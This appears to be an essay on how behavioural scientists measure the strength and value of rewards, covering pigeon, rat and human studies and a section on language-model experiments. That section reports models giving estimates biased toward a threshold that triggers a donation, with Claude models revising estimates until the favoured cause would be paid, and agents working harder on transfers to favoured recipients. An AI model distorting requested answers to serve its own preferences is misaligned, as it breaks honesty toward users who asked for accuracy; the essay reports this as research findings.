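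The equation fits a wide range of data. Nevin and Grace favour a different measure of strength, but in *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect* (2000) they call the equation an excellent description of responding on interval schedules under most conditions, though it fails at very high rates of reward and in long sessions. Nobody observes Re, however, which weakens the equation as an argument against absolute strength. Researchers usually estimate Re from the same response rates it is supposed to explain, so a good fit does not prove that unseen alternatives are responsible. The experiment that gave pigeons a second source of reward is better evidence, because the experimenters supplied and controlled the alternative.

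### Strength as resistance to disruption

Nevin and Grace argue that two responses may occur at the same rate but differ in how well they survive a disturbance. They compare behaviour to a concrete wall, which steel rods make stronger, though an observer can't see how strong until the wall bears a load. They measure the strength of a response by how little its rate falls, as a proportion of its normal rate, when something disrupts it.

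In a 1974 experiment, Nevin trained pigeons with two alternating signals. Pecking earned 60 rewards an hour during one and 20 during the other. He then gave the pigeons free food between signals, which made them peck less. Pecking always fell by a smaller proportion during the signal with the higher reward rate. Similar experiments that fed the pigeons beforehand or stopped the rewards gave the same result. The pigeons never had to choose between the two signals, so this resistance to disruption does not depend on a choice between them.

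Resistance also differs from response rate. In 1990 Nevin and colleagues trained pigeons under three signals and then disrupted their pecking on the right-hand key:

| Signal | Rewards per hour, right key | Rewards per hour, left key | Normal pecking on right key | Resistance of right-key pecking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 45 | lowest | high |
| B | 15 | 0 | middle | low |
| C | 60 | 0 | highest | high |

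Herrnstein's equation correctly predicts the order of the normal pecking rates, but it does not readily explain why the slowest pecking was about as hard to disrupt as the fastest. Resistance seemed to depend on all the food the pigeon received during a signal, whichever key produced it. The same thing can happen outside the laboratory. A therapist rewarded a child for eating properly, and the child stole food less often. But when staff physically blocked the thefts, the child kept trying for far longer than they had before the rewards began.

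Grace and Nevin (1997) measured resistance and choice in the same sessions with four pigeons. In one part of the session, the pigeons pecked for access to one of two reward schedules. In the other, the schedules alternated and free food disrupted the pecking. Pecking tended to be harder to disrupt on the schedule that a pigeon preferred. When preference was stronger or weaker than expected from the reward rates, resistance tended to deviate in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.52. Nevin and Grace conclude that both measures reflect a single underlying quantity, which they liken to mass.

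Even if they are right, that quantity is not quite the absolute value of an option. Pecks on the right key under signal A were hard to disrupt partly because the left key provided plenty of food, so their resistance reflects the whole situation more than what the right key offered. Disturbances also have no common unit, since experimenters measure some in grams of food and others in electric shock. Nevin and Grace therefore apply the same disturbance to two responses and take the ratio of their resistances. They acknowledge that the result is a measure of "relative rather than absolute behavioral mass".

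The agreement between preference and resistance to change also has exceptions. Animals prefer a signal under which every response is rewarded to one under which only some are, yet when the rewards stop, they give up sooner if every response had been rewarded. Nevin and Grace reply that the end of rewards is more noticeable to an animal that was getting one every time, and so disrupts it more. That is plausible, but they illustrated their model by estimating four parameters from nine measurements, which they admit is not a good test. Williams and Bell (2000) object that preference and resistance disagree in several other experiments. *Are preference and resistance to change convergent expressions of stimulus value?* describes one such conflict, in which experimenters pair two equally rewarded signals with different alternatives, one richer and one leaner, and then test preference in brief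 trials without rewards.

Resistance to change can also fail to reflect differences in reward size. In *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change*, Costa, da Silva and colleagues (2025) paid three students 5 Brazilian centavos per reward during one signal and 50 during another. The students clicked at similar rates during both. When the researchers replaced the mouse with a stiff button that took about 70 times as much force, responding fell by similar amounts during both signals, except in one student's last few sessions of one test. Four more students, who received coins or snacks immediately, showed no consistent difference either. But when the researchers varied the frequency of rewards instead of their size, the same four generally persisted more during the signal with more frequent rewards. The researchers never asked any of the students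 to choose between the two payments, but it is hard to believe they would have been indifferent to a tenfold difference.

Simon, Bernardy and Cowie (2020), in *On the "Strength" of Behavior*, would drop the concept of response strength. They ask whether a student who whispers through a whole lecture behaves more or less strongly than one who shouts a single answer in four years, and argue that the comparison depends on the measure and the period chosen. They prefer to describe how behaviour is spread over time. Because measures of strength often disagree, their criticism is persuasive against treating strength as a hidden cause that every measure must reflect. It is a weaker objection to measuring how many responses an option will sustain in a particular setting, because researchers can count those responses.

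## How much work an option sustains

When each reward required one touch of a card, Alex worked at least as fast for comments about his schedule as for his favourite game. If each had required fifty, he might have given up on the comments long before the game. Behaviour analysts test this by raising the number of responses required for each reward. Absolute strength here means how much work someone will do for an option at a given response requirement, or the highest requirement they will meet to get it.

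### Breakpoints and demand curves

The simplest method is a progressive-ratio schedule, in which the requirement rises after every reward. Stocco, Purpura and colleagues used one with rats in *Time to choose* (2025). A rat pressed a lever once for its first reward, twice for its second and four times for its third. The requirement then rose through 9, 12, 15 and 20 presses and eventually into the hundreds, and the session ended when the rat had gone 30 minutes without earning a reward. The breakpoint is the largest requirement a subject completes before stopping.

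A breakpoint is convenient to measure because it takes few sessions and the subject never has to compare the reward with another one. But it depends partly on the tester's decisions. Near the top of that sequence, the number of presses required jumps from 492 to 603, so a rat willing to press 500 times gets the same breakpoint as one willing to press 600 times. A shorter time limit would lower the breakpoints of subjects that work slowly, however much they wanted the reward.

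A demand curve contains more information because it shows how much of a good someone takes at each price, in money or in work. *Application of operant demand in autism and developmental disabilities* (Kim, Shawler and Gilroy, 2026) gives the example of a child who solves maths problems to earn breaks. As the price of a break rises, the child at first solves more problems in total, to avoid losing breaks. Economists call demand inelastic over this range. Beyond some price, the child gives up so many breaks that total work falls, and demand becomes elastic. Total work peaks at the price where demand changes from inelastic to elastic.

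Like response rates, both measures depend on what else is available, including the same reward outside the test. A low breakpoint may therefore mean only that the person can get the reward elsewhere with less work. Kim and colleagues reviewed 30 articles on people with autism and other developmental disabilities, published between 2017 and 2025, and found that researchers had rarely examined how these alternatives affect the measures.

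In 2008 Hursh and Silberberg proposed an equation for the demand curve that many researchers now use:

log Q = log Q0 + k(e^(−αQ0C) − 1).

Q is the amount taken, C is the price in responses, and Q0 is the amount taken when the price is close to zero. The constant k sets how far consumption can fall, in powers of ten, so a k of 2 lets it fall to a hundredth of Q0. The parameter α describes how quickly consumption falls as the price rises. Hursh and Silberberg called 1/α the good's "essential value". A high essential value means that people keep buying the good as it becomes more expensive.

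The equation multiplies price by Q0 because portion sizes are arbitrary. If Nora eats ten biscuits when they are free, she should eat 20 free halves after the tester cuts each biscuit in half. Five responses for half a biscuit is the same price as ten for a whole one, and Q0C is 100 in both cases. Her consumption should therefore fall by the same proportion, leaving α unchanged. This would solve a problem with ranking toys against sweets, where the result depended on how long the tester let a child keep the toy. But the prediction does not always hold. In an experiment with hens, the estimated essential value of food increased when the hens had less time to eat each serving.

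Essential value also has a simple connection with work. Write y for αQ0C. Total work is the amount taken multiplied by the price, which gives

QC = (y/α) × 10^(k(e^(−y) − 1)).

If two goods have the same k, their work curves peak at the same value of y, so the height of each peak is proportional to 1/α. A good with twice the essential value sustains twice as much work at its peak. Essential value therefore has a meaningful zero, which is no work, and a unit, which is one response. But that unit isn't comparable between people, because a hundred presses may be harder for Felix than for Nora.

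The equation's predicted consumption never reaches zero, so it cannot predict a breakpoint. Researchers also cannot enter the work requirement at which a subject stops, because consumption there is zero and zero has no logarithm. *Complex 33-beam simulated galactic cosmic radiation exposure impacts cognitive function* fitted the equation to the behaviour of mice working for milk, and avoided the logarithm problem by adding 0.1 to every amount consumed.

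### When the curves cross

A person can take more of one good at a low price and more of another at a high price. Suppose someone can earn two snacks, A and B, in separate sessions:

| Responses per snack | A taken | B taken | Work for A | Work for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 20 | 2 | 5 | 40 | 100 |

The person takes more of A when each snack requires one response, but more of B when each requires 20. If their choices follow these amounts, a preference test will rank A first at one response and B first at 20. Both rankings are correct, and the person's tastes haven't changed.

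With k at 2, Hursh and Silberberg's equation fits both goods exactly if α is 0.0021 for A and 0.00035 for B, though four numbers can't confirm the equation. The curves cross at a price of about seven responses. B has about six times the essential value of A, although the person takes more of A when both require almost no work. Essential value describes how well consumption holds up as the price rises, while Q0 describes how much the person takes when the price is near zero.

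Drug researchers had long treated preference, peak response rate and breakpoint as measures of a single property, a drug's "reinforcing efficacy", but the three often gave conflicting results. Bickel, Marsch and Carroll argued in 2000 that this happens because each measure samples a different part of demand. Preference reflects how much of each drug the subject takes at the work requirements used in the test. Peak response rate corresponds to the top of the work curve, and breakpoint to how much work a dose can require before demand falls off. If the three measures describe different features of a curve, they need not rank two drugs the same way.

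The argument fits the example well, but experiments only partly support it. In rats that worked for food or fat, the work requirement at which total work peaked correlated with the breakpoint for fat but not for food. *Evaluating contributions of progressive ratio analysis to economic metrics of demand* (2025) describes a test in which 96 adults with disabilities made a simple response, such as rolling a die, to earn things they liked. Their progressive-ratio results did not correlate with the elasticity of their demand but did predict several other features of the demand curve. A breakpoint is therefore a poor substitute for the whole curve, even if it reflects part of it.

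### Preferences that change with the price

Reversals like the one between A and B occur. Tustin (1994), in *Preference for reinforcers under varying schedule arrangements*, reported three case studies of people with intellectual disabilities who worked for rewards such as sensory stimulation or attention while a computer program increased the number of responses required for each reward. One person preferred one of two rewards when each required a single response, but preferred the other when each required ten. Another person's preference stayed the same as the requirement increased.

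A preference can also appear only when the rewards take enough work to earn. DeLeon, Iwata and colleagues (1997), in *Emergence of Reinforcer Preference as a Function of Schedule Requirements*, gave two people with developmental disabilities two panels to press, each for a different reward. The number of presses required for both rewards rose from 1 to 2, 5, 10 and 20. When both rewards were foods, neither was clearly preferred at 1 press, but a clear preference emerged at 5 or 10. When one was a food and the other a leisure item, no clear preference emerged at any number of presses.

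One explanation is that two foods can replace each other. When both take few presses, a person can have plenty of each and loses little by mixing them. But when both take many presses, working for the less attractive food leaves fewer presses for the better one. A toy doesn't satisfy hunger, so someone who wants both food and play may keep working for some of each even when both take many presses. An even split when few presses are required could therefore occur despite a large difference in value, or because the person wants both for different reasons.

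Tustin's and DeLeon's studies together involved only five people. Meisch and Gomez (2016), in *Concurrent nonindependent fixed‐ratio schedules of alcohol self‐administration*, found reversals in a more controlled experiment with five monkeys. The monkeys touched spouts with their lips to earn small drinks of 8% or 16% alcohol. Both drinks always required the same number of touches, and touches on either spout counted towards both. When a drink required one touch, all five monkeys preferred the weaker alcohol. As the requirement rose, all five made a larger share of their touches for the stronger alcohol. Two came to prefer it clearly and two slightly. Lucas, the monkey with the least experience of alcohol, changed least. When Meisch and Gomez lowered the requirement again, the monkeys went back to the weaker alcohol.

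Because the monkeys returned to their original preference, a lasting change in taste is an unlikely explanation. The stronger drink provides twice as much alcohol for the same number of touches, so a monkey that prefers the weaker drink but also wants a certain amount of alcohol has a reason to switch when each drink requires more touches.

### Whether rankings predict harder work

Earlier experiments showed that people will work for low-ranked items when each item requires only one response. Penrod and colleagues tested whether they still do so as the number of required responses increases. For three of the four participants, high-ranked items sustained work at higher requirements than low-ranked items did. For the fourth, both were equally effective at every requirement tested. The rankings therefore gave some information about how much work an item would sustain, but items that sustained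 equal work at a low requirement did not always do so at a higher one.

Glover, Roane and colleagues (2008), in *Preference for Reinforcers Under Progressive‐ and Fixed‐Ratio Schedules*, measured breakpoints for a high-ranked and a low-ranked item, both separately and together. All the participants did more work for the high-ranked item in both arrangements. The researchers then offered both items at once and set the number of responses each required according to its breakpoint. In one case the high-ranked item required 23 responses and the low-ranked item required two, and the person still did more work for the high-ranked item. This gives some idea of the size of the gap, whereas a preference test would have recorded the same ranking whether the person was willing to make one extra response or 21.

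A low-ranked item may still sustain enough work to be useful. In their second experiment, Francisco and colleagues found that low-ranked items continued to work as reinforcers as the number of responses required gradually rose. A teacher who can't give a child the top-ranked item in class may therefore be able to use a lower-ranked one, even for tasks that require several responses. The item's breakpoint, unlike its rank, shows roughly how much work the teacher can ask for.

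Results are less consistent for children who misbehave to get out of tasks. In *Does preference rank predict substitution for the reinforcer for problem behavior*, Frank-Crawford and colleagues (2018) examined whether an item's rank predicted how well it supported compliance at five levels of required work. In some cases, the children selected all the items equally at every level. In others, they selected higher-ranked items more often as the work increased, or the ranking predicted the results only partly. The ranking came from a test that required very little work, and only some of the children's demand curves had the shape that would make it useful when more work was required.

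People stop working for even a favourite item when the work requirement gets high enough. Gilroy, Waits and Feck (2021), in *Extending stimulus preference assessment with the operant demand framework*, chose highly preferred items and used progressive-ratio schedules to estimate where demand for each one was inelastic and where it was elastic. They then tested each item separately at work requirements from both ranges, and the amount of work people did changed as expected from the demand curves. For a teacher deciding how many problems to set before each break, such estimates are more useful than knowing only that breaks rank first. It also makes little sense to call an item "a strong reinforcer" without saying how much work is required to earn it.

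*Preliminary Demonstration of Concurrent-Chains Progressive Ratio Schedules* (Lewis and Cariveau, 2026) combined the two kinds of test. Ordinarily in this procedure, a person chooses between signals for several interventions and then receives the chosen one. This identifies a favourite but may lead a therapist to reject others that the person would also accept. Lewis and Cariveau added a progressive-ratio schedule between the choice and the intervention, so that the person had to work for what they had chosen. Two of the four participants preferred a single intervention, and the researchers had to remove it to see how they ranked the rest. For the other two, the interventions could be ranked by their breakpoints, but the differences were small.

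This procedure can indicate how much more a person prefers one intervention to another, which a simple choice cannot. But it still measures each intervention relative to the others on offer, because a person may stop working for one when another becomes more worth the effort. Lewis and Cariveau therefore describe the result as the degree of relative preference.

A work test can also miss a difference that another test detects. *Optimisation of cognitive performance in rodent operant (touchscreen) testing* compared strawberry milkshake with a 1.5% saccharin solution. The rodents' breakpoints did not differ detectably between the two, but the milkshake was clearly the more effective reward when each reward required a small, fixed number of responses. This may be because animals on a progressive-ratio schedule soon earn rewards only rarely, so they have fewer chances to respond to how good each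 one is.

### Rats that work for cocaine but choose sweet water

Drug research provides one of the clearest conflicts between how hard animals work for a reward and which reward they choose. In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010) trained 29 rats to press levers for intravenous cocaine one day and water sweetened with calorie-free saccharin the next. At one press per reward, most rats took the maximum of 30 rewards in a three-hour session, so this stage could not show which reward was stronger.

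The researchers next used a progressive-ratio schedule that required three more presses after each reward. The average breakpoint for cocaine was twice that for sweet water. They then let the same rats choose between the two rewards on each trial, with ten minutes between trials. The rats preferred sweet water on the first day, and the preference grew over six days. Only five of the 29 preferred cocaine.

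The two tests gave inconsistent results for 65.5% of the rats. These rats chose sweet water even though they worked harder for cocaine or about equally hard for both. Across all the rats, the difference between the two breakpoints explained only 15% of the variation in choice.

Cantin and colleagues argue that the breakpoint was the biased measure. Cocaine is a stimulant, and doses taken close together accumulate. A rat that has just had several doses may press a lever more because the drug has made it more active, regardless of how much it values the next dose. Sweet water has no such effect. A progressive-ratio schedule would therefore overstate the value of cocaine. In the choice test, the ten-minute gaps gave the stimulant effect time to wear off.

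They tested this explanation with 23 more rats by adding a ten-minute wait after each reward on the progressive-ratio schedule. The breakpoint for cocaine fell to about the same level as the breakpoint for sweet water, which did not change. This is good evidence that the drug had inflated the amount of work. But that inflation explains only part of the conflict, because the same rats still immediately and strongly preferred sweet water when they had a choice, even though the breakpoints were now similar.

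The researchers also tested 12 rats with a long history of both rewards. These rats had an average breakpoint of 65 presses for cocaine and about 32 for sweet water, but chose cocaine on only about 10% of trials. The researchers gave them both levers for 45 minutes, with neither lever delivering anything, so no new cocaine could affect their pressing. The rats pressed the sweet-water lever more, especially in the first three minutes. This supports the idea that cocaine's stimulant effect had distorted the breakpoints. However, the rats were still choosing between two levers, so the test doesn't show how hard they would have worked for each reward alone.

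Cantin and colleagues conclude that choice is the more sensitive and reliable measure. The conflict that remained after the ten-minute wait may have another explanation, based on Bickel, Marsch and Carroll's argument. The choice test required few responses per reward, whereas a breakpoint depends on behaviour when many are required. If rats want sweet water much more than the other reward when both take few responses, but their demand for it falls faster as the requirement rises, they could usually choose it and still have equal breakpoints for the two. Both explanations may be partly right.

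The researchers also measured the size of the preference by increasing the number of lever presses required for sweet water until the rats chose each reward equally often. Cocaine always required two presses. Eleven rats reached this indifference point when sweet water required about eight times as many presses as cocaine (7.8 times when the requirement rose within a session and 8.5 times when it rose between sessions). When sweet water required 16 times as many presses, ten of the 11 had switched to cocaine. In another ten rats, the indifference point fell as the researchers diluted the saccharin, and at the weakest concentration the rats valued the two rewards about equally when both required the same number of presses.

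These indifference points show much more than the direction of a preference, because they express the value of sweet water in units of another reward. The rats were indifferent between about 16 presses for sweet water and two for cocaine, but this doesn't mean that sweet water was worth eight times as much at every level of work. If cocaine had required 20 presses, the same ratio would have put sweet water at 160, five times the breakpoint of about 32 in the group with a long history, so the ratio would probably have been smaller.

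The time between trials can bias choice too. Stocco and colleagues let rats choose between methamphetamine and food, with either 20 seconds or ten minutes between trials. At 20 seconds, some rats preferred the drug and others the food, but at ten minutes every rat preferred food except one, which had no preference. Stocco and colleagues also cite experiments in which cocaine made up about 75–80% of choices with short intervals but 25–35% with a ten-minute interval.

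Rats with short intervals may favour the drug because they choose while still under its influence, but this doesn't fully explain the methamphetamine results. In rats, methamphetamine has a half-life of about 55 minutes and cocaine about 15, so much less of methamphetamine's effect should wear off in ten minutes. Yet the longer interval reduced choices of methamphetamine more than choices of cocaine. Stocco and colleagues suggest that long intervals may make food more appealing, because rats normally earn food faster than drugs and so have to slow down more for it. If they are right, no interval is obviously neutral between food and drugs.

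A reward can change how active, tired or full an animal is, which affects how much it works, so work is not a neutral standard for correcting choice. Demand curves may agree with choice better than breakpoints do. Stocco and colleagues cite experiments in which rats' choices with long intervals correlated with the essential values of the drugs. Researchers who want to know how much a rat values a drug have to specify the work required to get it, the interval and the drug already in the rat's body.

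Animal welfare researchers face the same problem when they ask which resources captive animals need. Marian Dawkins argued in 1983 that elasticity could help to separate necessities from luxuries, because an animal should keep working for a necessity as the effort required increases. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001) made farmed mink push weighted doors to reach resources such as toys, an extra nest and a pool of water. The mink worked hardest for the pool. When the researchers shut them out of it, their levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose about as much as when they went without food. The cortisol result strengthens the finding because it doesn't depend on how easily a mink can push a door.

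### Offering language models preferred outcomes

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a similar test on seven language models. Repeated choices between pairs of outcomes can produce a consistent ranking, but the ranking alone doesn't show whether a model will do better work to bring about a high-ranked outcome, which is what they tested. In this test, absolute strength would be how much a model's work improves when an outcome depends on that work.

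They first asked each model to choose between outcomes in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. In the first three, each outcome was a number of lives saved, such as the lives of people of a certain nationality. From each model's choices they calculated a score for every outcome, then used the scores to predict choices they had held back. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area. By the usual standard for pairwise judgments, the models' preferences were very coherent.

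The models then wrote essays, grant proposal summaries and technical incident reports, and translated texts from Chinese to English. Zhou and Ackerman presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. They gave each model the same task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once with one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which of the two pieces was better, without seeing the promised outcomes. The researchers collected 8,400 such pairs.

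Excluding ties, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), where 50% would mean no difference. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. A small effect is possible, but the rankings had little influence on the quality of the work.

This could have happened because the models could not improve or the judges could not recognise better work. To check, Zhou and Ackerman promised a single good outcome, funding for a children's hospital, and varied only whether the prompt also urged the model to perform well. Pieces written with the extra instruction won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could write better and the judges could recognise it. Pieces also won 61.2% of the time when the model was told it was "world-class" rather than "skilled".

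| Comparison | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to perform well against not urged | 76.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The last row shows that promised outcomes can affect the work. When winning would fund something harmful, the models wrote worse pieces than when the prompt mentioned no outcome, even with refusals excluded. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, so this effect may come from that specific training rather than a general tendency to work harder for better outcomes. It is also possible that bad outcomes reduce a model's effort while differences between good outcomes hardly affect it. Most of the low-ranked outcomes still involved saving lives, so a low rank did not mean an outcome was bad.

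The test is a limited measure of how strongly the models value an outcome. The models produced one piece per prompt, and the work required for the outcome never increased, so the results do not form a demand curve. A model also had no way to know whether the sponsor existed or how much extra quality would raise its chance of winning. A person who doubted the promise might also ignore it, however much they cared about the outcome.

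Effort may depend on preference when the task itself brings about the outcome. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploratory test in which models acting as agents put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. In another test, a user asked for an accurate estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and said that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Most models gave estimates biased towards that side, and Claude models often revised theirs until the good cause would get the money.

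These results don't contradict Zhou and Ackerman's. An estimate above a threshold triggers the donation, and a completed transfer delivers the money, whereas a better essay only improves the chance of winning a prize. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and others (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A closer equivalent of a breakpoint would be the number of failed attempts after which a model abandons a transfer, measured separately for each recipient.

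## How comparing options changes their apparent value

Seeing two options together can change how much a person values each one. A pairwise judgment may therefore fail to show which option the person would value more if they met each alone, as well as how much more they would value it. If Nora picks coffee over tea when offered both, she may still value tea more when each is offered alone. This differs from an item ranking low because the rest of the set is good, or losing its lead when it takes more work to earn. People's tastes could stay the same in those cases.

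As a measure of absolute strength, this section mostly uses the value people put on an option when they see it alone. Experimenters usually ask how much people would pay for the option or how happy it makes them.

### Two dictionaries

Psychologists distinguish joint evaluation, in which a person compares several options at once, from separate evaluation, in which a person sees only one. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) treats these as the ends of a continuum, since someone who views houses one at a time still remembers the previous one. To keep people from comparing options, the best-controlled experiments show each option to a different group.

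Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were studying music and wanted a second-hand music dictionary for between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. One group saw both dictionaries and said how much they would pay for each, while two other groups each saw only one. The average prices were:

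| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both | $19 | $27 |
| Students who saw one | $24 | $20 |

The difference between the two groups that each saw one dictionary could be due to chance, since a gap that large would appear about one time in ten if there were no real difference. The change between the two rows is much too large to be explained by chance.

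Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Students all know that a torn cover is a defect, but few know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. A student who sees only one dictionary therefore judges it mainly by its cover. A student who sees both can tell that one has twice as many entries, and gives the number of entries more weight.

If this is right, the reversal should disappear when people know enough to judge the difficult attribute by itself. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD changers, one that held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, and another that held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. All the students learned that less distortion meant better sound, but only some learned that ratings on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%.

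| | 5 discs, less distortion | 20 discs, more distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Range unknown, saw both | $228 | $204 |
| Range unknown, saw one | $212 | $256 |
| Range known, saw both | $222 | $186 |
| Range known, saw one | $222 | $177 |

Once the students knew the range, those who saw one machine gave nearly the same prices as those who saw both. So comparing options doesn't always change their apparent value, but it does when it gives people information they lack.

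Knowing how scores are distributed can change how far apart people rate two options, even when they judge each one separately. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a college applicant's potential from 0 to 10, given her score on an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw only one score. When students knew only that higher scores were better, the rating for a score of 1,400 was just 0.7 points higher than the rating for 1,100. The difference was 2.3 points when they knew that the average score was 1,250, and 5.3 points when they knew that scores ranged from 1,100 to 1,400. Rating options one at a time therefore doesn't guarantee a stable interval scale.

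### When less seems better

The dictionaries involved a trade-off, so a student could reasonably prefer either. Hsee (1998) removed the trade-off in *Less Is Better*. He asked 104 students to imagine a clearance sale at a shop where sets of dinnerware usually cost $30 to $60. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. The larger set therefore had seven more usable pieces than the smaller one.

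| | 24 pieces, all intact | 40 pieces, 31 intact |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both | $29.70 | $32.03 |
| Students who saw one | $32.69 | $23.25 |

Students who saw only the larger set offered about $9 less than students who saw only the smaller one. Seeing both sets raised offers for the larger one by almost $9 and lowered offers for the smaller one by $3. Perhaps the students who saw the larger set alone took the breakages as a sign of poor quality, but this can't explain a similar result with ice cream. Students shown one serving offered $2.26 for seven ounces heaped in a five-ounce cup and $1.66 for eight ounces in a ten-ounce cup. Students shown both servings offered more for the larger one.

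Hsee points out that none of the students who saw only one option knowingly preferred less to more, because they didn't know about the other option. But people who evaluate an option separately still compare it with something. These students judged the ice cream against its cup and the intact plates against the whole set. In another of his experiments, students told that a friend had given them a $45 scarf thought the friend was more generous than students told about a $55 coat did. The first group had read that the shop's scarves cost $5 to $50, and the second that its coats cost $50 to $500.

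Comparing two options can also change how much people value both without changing which one they prefer. Hsee and colleagues cite work by Hsee and Leclerc in which low-quality products became more attractive when people saw them together, while high-quality products became less attractive. The ranking stayed the same, so a study that recorded only the ranking would have missed these changes.

### Differences that matter less later

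People usually compare options side by side when choosing, but then live with only the one they chose. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argue that choosers therefore overestimate how much some differences will matter to them. They asked 249 students to imagine that they had published a book of their own poems. Some students rated how happy they would be with each of four sales figures, from 1 (extremely unhappy) to 9 (extremely happy). The others saw and rated only one figure.

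| Copies sold | 0 | 80 | 160 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who saw all four figures | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 8.5 |
| Students who saw one figure | 2.2 | 7.1 | 7.6 | 7.9 |

Students who saw all the figures rated 240 copies 2.3 points higher than 160. Among students who each saw only one figure, the difference was only 0.3 points. Students who saw only the figure of 80 copies expected to be happy with it, but those who could compare it with 160 and 240 rated it well below the middle of the scale, on the unhappy side.

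Hsee and Zhang's explanation is that people can usually tell whether a single outcome is good or bad, but not how good or how bad. If so, they should overestimate the difference between two good outcomes, or between two bad ones, but not the difference between a good outcome and a bad one. The first step in the table fits this, since students who saw all four figures underestimated the difference between selling nothing and selling 80 copies. Familiar outcomes should be an exception. When the researchers replaced sales with a professor's grade for the book, the two groups did give almost identical answers.

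These sales were imaginary, and students who rate four outcomes on one scale have an obvious reason to spread out their answers. The researchers' second study used the real experience of reading lists of 10 or 25 pleasant or unpleasant words. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021) repeated both studies with 824 people online in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, but changed the word task to copying and pasting. The poem result replicated, but the word result did not.

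Hsee and Zhang's third study is the best evidence that such mistakes affect choices. Students in China chose between writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. They could not save the chocolate for later. About 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate. Other students received one of these combinations without hearing of the alternative. On a scale from −4 to 4, those who wrote about a success averaged 2.41 and those who wrote about a failure averaged −0.71. The larger chocolate alone brought no more pleasure than the smaller one.

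When the researchers asked another group which combination would make other students happier, 66% picked the failure and the larger chocolate. This suggests that the choosers weren't just putting something else ahead of happiness. Students who had chosen for themselves, and so knew about both chocolates, were also happier if they had picked the success. This comparison is weaker, because the students who picked the success may have been different to begin with.

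### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

In Hsee's experiments people gave prices whether they saw one option or two. A different kind of reversal occurs when the type of answer changes from a choice to a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets. Each pair contained a safe bet and a long shot with a similar average payoff, such as these:

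| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

In each pair, the students chose whether they would rather play the safe bet or the long shot. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they asked a higher price for the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they asked more for the safe bet only 6% of the time. Carelessness alone would not produce such a large difference between the two rates.

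The students' ratings of how strongly they preferred the bet they chose did not reveal the problem. On a four-point scale, they rated their preference for the safe bet at 3.10 when their prices contradicted it and 3.06 when their prices agreed. Fourteen students also played the bets on a roulette wheel for cash, under rules that made it best to state their true price. They still priced the long shot higher in 56% of the cases in which they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic include a transcript of an interview with a student who chose a safe bet three times out of three. He priced it at 400 points each time, but asked 500, 650 and 550 for the long shot. When the interviewer asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and his choices, he said yes.

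Suppose Nora chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but would sell the safe bet for $4 and the long shot for $6. Her answers are inconsistent, because her prices imply that she should choose the long shot. Her prices may not match her choices, or her choices themselves may be circular. Offering her $5 in place of either bet would help to tell which. If she takes $5 over the long shot, her $6 price was too high by the standard of her own choices. If she takes the long shot over $5, and $5 over the safe bet, her choices are circular.

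Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, conclude that preference reversals occur mainly because people overprice bets with a small chance of a large prize. Economists still dispute how much circular choices contribute.

The overpricing has two related explanations. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards for the chance of losing. If they adjust too little, a $16 prize leaves much more room for error than a $4 prize. People choosing between two bets have no such natural starting point. Tversky and colleagues argue that people give payoffs more weight when pricing than when choosing because a payoff and a price are both amounts of money, an effect they call scale compatibility.

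On either account, the price Nora puts on the long shot poorly predicts what she would choose. Pricing options one at a time gives values with a unit and a zero, which pairwise judgments lack, but the way the question is asked can distort those prices. In the first experiment, students asked an average of $3.56 more for the long shots than the bets' expected payout. Lichtenstein and Slovic asked another 66 students for the most they would pay to play a bet, instead of the least they would sell it for. These students bid much less for long shots, and their prices contradicted their choices less often.

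### Values learned in one pair and used in another

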